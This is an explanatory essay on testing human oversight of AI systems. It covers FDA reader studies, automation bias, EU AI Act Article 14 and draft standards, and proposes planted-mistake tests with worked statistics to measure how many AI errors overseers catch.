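Medical imaging has an established way to test clinicians working with AI, called a reader study. According to the FDA's 2025 draft, these studies are typically the main evidence for AI that helps clinicians interpret images. Most have a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which several clinicians (the readers) each interpret the same set of images with and without the AI. The manufacturer compares their answers with a reference standard, which is the best available method for determining whether the patient has the disease, such as a biopsy. The readers must not know the reference result.

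Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the readers correctly identify, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom they correctly clear. A reader can raise one while lowering the other. If the AI makes radiologists more nervous, they may call more images abnormal, which would find more cancers but also raise more false alarms.

To separate this effect from a real improvement, readers can score how suspicious each image looks, for example from 0 to 100. For every possible cut-off between normal and abnormal, the manufacturer plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity), which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect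 separation. If a radiologist becomes more cautious and adds 10 points to every score, the area doesn't change.

#### A number to pass

A study of this kind usually has a numerical criterion, unlike a human factors validation test. Under the 2025 draft, the manufacturer should fix its main measures and acceptance criteria in advance and judge the result by its confidence interval. Suppose a study estimates that the AI increases the average area under the curve by 0.05, and the criterion is an increase above zero. The result would pass with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09 but fail with one from −0.01 to 0.11, because the second interval includes zero.

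The FDA can ask for numerical results on how well radiologists read images because their errors are much more common than a nurse's errors in reading doses. If radiologists miss 20% of tumours, a few hundred images are enough to measure an improvement, but a nurse who misreads 1 dose in 10,000 would hardly ever make that error in a test.

The choice of images can still distort the result. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as too poor to analyse. That app will seem more accurate if some of the photographs it rejects are good images of difficult cases. Suppose it rejects 20 of 200 photographs and is right about 171 of the other 180. Its accuracy is 95% if the manufacturer ignores the rejected photographs, and 85.5% if it counts them all as failures, a worst case the FDA recommends checking. Somebody also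 has to diagnose the rejected patients without the app's help, and those patients may be the hardest to diagnose.

#### When the AI is wrong

A reader study includes the AI's mistakes, which makes it more realistic than a test in which every recommendation is correct. But sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so none of them measures the probability that a reader will accept wrong advice.

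In a hypothetical study of 200 images, half come from patients with the disease. The AI correctly classifies 90% of the images in each half.

| Images | Number | Readers correct without AI | Readers correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present, AI marks it | 90 | 82% | 95% |
| Disease present, AI misses it | 10 | 62% | 40% |
| Disease absent, AI marks nothing | 90 | 90% | 95% |
| Disease absent, AI raises a false alarm | 10 | 80% | 60% |

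With the AI, readers' overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 89.5% and their specificity from 89% to 91.5%. These gains would give the manufacturer good evidence for authorisation. But when the AI misses the disease, readers also miss it 60% of the time, compared with 38% when they read those images alone. The human error probability (HEP) for catching the AI's omissions is thus 60%, of which the AI accounts for 22 percentage points. When the AI raises a false alarm, readers accept it 40% of the time, twice their error rate on the same images without the AI.

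The FDA need not reject the device for this reason, because patients are better off with it on average. But the separate figures would show how much that benefit depends on the AI's accuracy. The AI raises readers' sensitivity by 13 percentage points when it marks the disease and lowers it by 22 points when it doesn't. If readers behave the same way elsewhere, the AI would lower their overall sensitivity once it missed more than about 37% of diseased patients. At a hospital whose older scanner caused it to miss 30%, it would raise sensitivity by only 2.5 points instead of 9.5.

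The manufacturer could produce this table with little extra work, since it already knows what the AI marked on every image and what each reader decided. The figures for the AI's mistakes would be less precise than the averages because they would come from fewer patients. If 10 readers each review the same 10 cases the AI missed, they produce 100 readings of only 10 patients. The FDA warns that ignoring repeated observations of the same patient can make a result look more certain than it is.

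Researchers can also vary the AI, as they did with accurate and biased models in the clinician study that Stein summarises. A manufacturer could similarly show readers some deliberately wrong marks. This would measure how readers respond to bad advice, but not how often the real AI would give it.

Readers may also behave differently in a study than at work. If 1 patient in 200 has the disease, a random set of 200 images will contain about one case, so studies usually include a much larger share of diseased patients. Readers who keep finding disease may search more carefully than they would on an ordinary day, when nearly every image is normal and the AI is nearly always right. They may also have more time and fewer interruptions in a study than at work.

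A manufacturer that wants better data on the AI's mistakes can add more images that the AI gets wrong. It can then give those images less weight when calculating overall sensitivity and specificity, which restores the normal proportions. But it can't correct for any extra wariness that the added mistakes cause in the people reading the images.

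## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to notice when a system goes wrong, remain aware of automation bias and overrule the system. The article does not specify how many of the system's mistakes they must catch. Article 9(8) requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds", but it is unclear whether these apply to the overseers or only to the software.

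The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a software company might sell an employer a program that compares job applications with the employer's stated requirements and recommends whom to reject. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and a recruiter who reviews each recommendation is the overseer.

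The EU AI Act, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists hiring among the high-risk uses in Annex III. The annex also includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so an AI adviser in a power station's control room could also qualify.

### The clauses of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

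Under paragraph 3, the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows a recruiter which requirement an applicant failed. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many applications a recruiter reviews in a day. The provider must identify either kind of measure before it supplies the system.

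Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do.

| Ability | Example for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the program misreads some scanned certificates, and can spot when it has |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Realises that she may be accepting recommendations out of habit |
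| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interviews an applicant whom the program rejected |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | Halts the program before it sends any more rejections |

The provider must make these five abilities possible "as appropriate and proportionate", but a recruiter could have all of them and still accept 30% of the program's mistakes.

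Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these safeguards, because people may know what they should do and still not do it, as with the pilots who complied with a false engine alert in the simulator. Help with interpretation may not be enough either, as the study of clinicians using a biased model suggests.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the fields most likely to use the technology.

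The word "separately" is important because a second review catches fewer errors when the second reviewer defers to the first. Suppose each reviewer accepts 25% of false matches. If they work independently, both accept about 6%. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, both accept about 16%. The rule covers only matches, so it doesn't help when the software fails to recognise someone.

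The deployer's main duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employer that lets a recruiter override the program but criticises her whenever she does has arguably not given her real authority. Like Article 14, Article 26(2) specifies no test score or error rate.

### New dates and the position of medical devices

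The Act has been law since 2024, but Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these articles because standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change their wording.

The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

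Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the software company first sells its hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus kept medical devices within the direct scope of Article 14. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, while products in Section B, including aircraft, get their AI requirements through their own sector's rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe, which represents the device industry, reports that the European Parliament had wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into sector law, but the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed.

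The Omnibus created another way to reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited because a law in Section A already provides equivalent or better protection. A manufacturer may argue that its usability tests make Article 14 unnecessary, but the tests would provide little evidence about automation bias if every AI recommendation in them was correct. This power does not cover Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to relax a hospital's duty to assign competent overseers.

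A separate proposal of 16 December 2025 to simplify the device regulations may go further (European Parliament, 2025). It would move medical devices to Section B, where the high-risk requirements would apply only if a further Commission act imposed them (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*).

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission propose rules adapted to AI devices. It also wants healthcare institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU. As of December 2026, Article 14 is due to apply to medical devices in August 2028,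 but it may never apply to them directly.

### Do the thresholds apply to the overseer?

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test a high-risk system before supplying it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For the hiring program, a threshold might be that at least 98% of recommendations are correct. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the provider to declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions. Neither article specifies the threshold or the level of accuracy.

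These provisions clearly cover the program. Whether they also cover the recruiter is open to argument.

Several parts of the Act support a narrow reading. Article 9(8) refers to testing AI systems, not the people who use them. The European Commission's *Article 9* page shows that paragraph 3 limits risk management to risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider of recruitment software, for example, can do little about a recruiter's lapses in concentration.

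The Omnibus also rewrote the Act's provision on AI literacy, under which providers and deployers now need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This makes it less likely that the Act requires numerical proof of an individual's vigilance.

The argument for a broader reading starts with Article 9(6), which requires testing to ensure that a system complies with every requirement in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. If Article 9(8) governs all of this testing, the provider needs a metric and a threshold for whether people can oversee the system effectively.

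Article 9(5) supports the same conclusion, because it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable after the provider has taken its safety measures. Suppose the program is wrong in 2% of cases and the provider considers wrong decisions in 0.5% of cases acceptable. If the provider relies on the recruiter to bring the error rate down to that level, it has assumed that she catches 75% of the mistakes, even if its documents don't include that figure. The same paragraph requires the provider to consider the training and experience it can expect the deployer to have.

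Overreliance may also count as foreseeable misuse. If the instructions require the recruiter to check each recommendation but she approves them without checking, she is not using the program as intended. Under a draft European standard on AI risk management, misuse can be unintentional, and foreseeable behaviour includes that of all relevant users.

The broader reading is more persuasive for what the provider controls, such as the display, the instructions and the working conditions it specifies. Otherwise, a provider could reduce its calculated risk by relying on an untested safeguard. The broader reading is less persuasive for the people each deployer later assigns, because the provider may never meet them.

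Even the broader reading doesn't necessarily lead to a human error probability (HEP). The provider could choose "95% of test users can find the override button" as its metric, which doesn't measure how many mistakes those users notice.

The European Commission has not yet issued guidelines on the requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14, but it plans to. *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) covers only which systems are high-risk.

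### The draft standards

Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing the standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is aimed more at software companies than at employers.

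The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists clauses on reaction timeframes, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. "Limitations on residual risk" appears under measures that the deployer carries out, so it may restrict how much risk a provider can leave to the deployer's staff. For biometric systems, the list includes mechanisms to keep reviewers independent.

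Clause 5.5.2 is titled "Testing for automation bias". DIN charges for the full draft, and the free contents list gives only the title and page number. The next main heading is on the same page, so the clause takes up less than a page and could hardly contain a detailed test method. It could contain a pass mark or refer to a method elsewhere. The title does not show whether providers have to observe people at work or report an error rate.

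The companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. Providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify any acceptable levels. Two companies selling similar hiring programs could therefore set quite different limits on wrong rejections.

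The draft also covers monitoring whether risk controls remain effective. This is relevant to the recruiter because *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, describes oversight as a mandatory risk control.

Older documents can point readers to the wrong standard for human oversight. VDE and the Spanish AI agency's interim guideline, AESIA (2025), both refer to Part 1 of the 18229 series, but the 2026 draft of Part 1, SIST's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

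### Why a checklist may not be enough

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to determine whether the overseer has learned about automation bias, has received adequate training and has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers work and record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

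An employer could complete that checklist before the recruiter had reviewed any applications. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any form of oversight could pass as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best possible.

Other scholars doubt the legal approach itself. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people are often unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person appears to be in charge. He proposed requiring agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they use the algorithm.

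Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the deployer's workplace. They question whether the Act should regulate the risk directly rather than only require awareness of it.

The experiments discussed earlier, such as the one on electronic prescribing, mostly support these doubts. They do not show that all oversight fails, because they studied people making decisions with an aid and did not test a complete set of Article 14 measures. But they are a good reason to measure oversight before relying on it.

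The main objection to measurement is cost. Langer and colleagues point out that good studies require specialists, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test when the software or staff change. Small companies would find these problems especially difficult. As one solution, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an empirical test if the checklist result is unclear.

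That compromise could miss the worst cases, because a recruiter who accepts nearly everything the program produces may still have a perfect checklist. It would be better to require a measurement of how many mistakes the overseer catches whenever the provider relies on her to make the remaining risk acceptable. A checklist may be sufficient if the program would be safe enough without her.

### A test with planted mistakes

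For the hiring program, the provider could collect 600 applications for which experts agree on the right recommendation. It would attach a wrong recommendation to 60 of them and the right one to the other 540. The wrong recommendations should include both rejections of qualified applicants and approvals of unqualified ones. Recruiters would then review all 600 with the normal screen, instructions and time limit, without knowing how many recommendations were wrong.

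Suppose they override 45 of the 60 wrong recommendations and 27 of the 540 correct ones. The catch rate is then 75% (95% interval about 63% to 84%), so the HEP for accepting a wrong recommendation is 25%. The false alarm rate is 5% (95% interval about 3.5% to 7%).

The catch rate alone is not enough. The table shows this for three kinds of overseer and 1,000 ordinary recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

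| Overseer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 5% | 5 | 49 |
| B | 90% | 15% | 2 | 147 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 980 |

Overseer B catches more mistakes than A but isn't better at recognising them. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates ability from caution, much as the area under the curve does in a reader study. Its usual measure of ability is:

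*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. *d*′ is 0.67 − (−1.64) for A and 1.28 − (−1.04) for B, or about 2.3 for both. They are equally perceptive, but B is more suspicious, so a training course that turned A into B would only have made her more cautious. A display that put the applicant's certificate next to the program's reading of it might improve both rates.

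The interval for the catch rate assumes 60 independent results. If six recruiters each see ten mistakes, the results are partly linked, because some recruiters are more careful than others. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same recruiter, the effective sample is:

60 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1] = about 32

The interval widens to about 58% to 87%. Adding recruiters would narrow it more efficiently than giving the same six more applications.

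Ten per cent of the recommendations in this test are wrong, compared with 2% in ordinary use, so the recruiters may be more alert than usual. The employer could instead add fictitious applicants to its normal work, with a planted mistake in 1 of every 50 applications. Collecting 60 results would then require 3,000 applications, which could take one recruiter 30 working days at 100 applications a day. No real applicant would lose a job because of the test, but the employer would have to keep the fictitious applicants out of its hiring records.

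### Whose staff take the test

The provider has to test the system before supplying it, when it may not know who the deployers will be. It can test it with people who resemble the expected users, giving them the training and time that its instructions specify. This would show whether competent people can oversee the system under those conditions, but not whether a particular employer's recruiters actually do.

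Suppose recruiters in the provider's test spend three minutes on each application and catch 85% of the program's mistakes. An employer allows its own staff 30 seconds, and they catch 50%. If the program makes 2,000 mistakes in 100,000 applications, the employer's staff miss 1,000, compared with 300 at the rate in the provider's test. The provider can say that the employer ignored the instructions, to which the employer can reply that it bought a tested product and trained its staff.

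The duties in Articles 14 and 26(2) would complement each other better if the provider and the deployer each tested what they control. The provider would run the large test and report the results and test conditions. It would also give the deployer a smaller set of planted mistakes to check its own staff. The deployer's results would be useful evidence of the competence that Article 26(2) requires, although the Act does not require this division of testing.

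The deployer's test could be fairly small. Suppose the deployer plants 20 mistakes and investigates if staff catch fewer than 14. Staff with a true catch rate of 85% would catch at least 14 about 98% of the time, and staff with a rate of 50% would do so only about 6% of the time. The provider would have to keep supplying new cases, because recruiters would remember the old ones and tell their colleagues.

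### A pass mark that could be defended

A single pass mark for every AI system would be hard to justify. An overseer who catches 75% of mistakes leaves wrong decisions in 0.5% of cases if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, but in 5% of cases if it is wrong 20% of the time. It makes more sense to start from the rate of accepted mistakes that the provider can justify:

minimum catch rate = 1 − (tolerable rate of accepted mistakes ÷ AI error rate)

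If an AI system has a 2% error rate and the tolerable rate is 0.5%, the overseer must catch at least 75% of the errors. If the tolerable rate is 0.1%, the overseer must catch at least 95%.

Catching exactly 45 of 60 would not be strong evidence for the 75% figure, because the true rate could be as low as 63%. If the provider wants the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 75%, the recruiters must catch at least 52 of 60. This threshold protects applicants but would fail some good overseers. Recruiters with a true catch rate of 90% would pass about 86% of the time, and those with a rate of 85% only about 44% of the time. Planting more mistakes would reduce the number of unfair failures.

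The pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms. In the table, overseer A prevents 15 wrong decisions but makes 49 new ones, so total errors rise from 20 to 54 per 1,000. Her oversight is still worthwhile if the errors she prevents are much more harmful than those she adds. Overriding a correct rejection might lead to an unnecessary interview, while accepting a wrong rejection could deprive a qualified applicant of a job.

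If an accepted mistake does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a needless override, A is better than no overseer. If it does more than about 33 times as much, B is better than A, even though B is more suspicious and overrides more often. The company should choose the ratio of harms before the test. Otherwise it could pick a value that makes its own overseers look good.

Another possible pass mark is that recruiters do at least as well with the program as without it, which is similar to the comparison in the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. This avoids choosing a tolerable error rate, but an unfair program could pass if the recruiters were already unfair.

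Unfairness is also the hardest problem to test with planted mistakes, because experts may not agree on which recommendations are wrong. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. A program might also reject slightly more women than equally qualified men, with a plausible reason each time. A recruiter who sees one application at a time could not detect this, however alert she was. The employer would have to compare the outcomes of many applications in a retrospective review.
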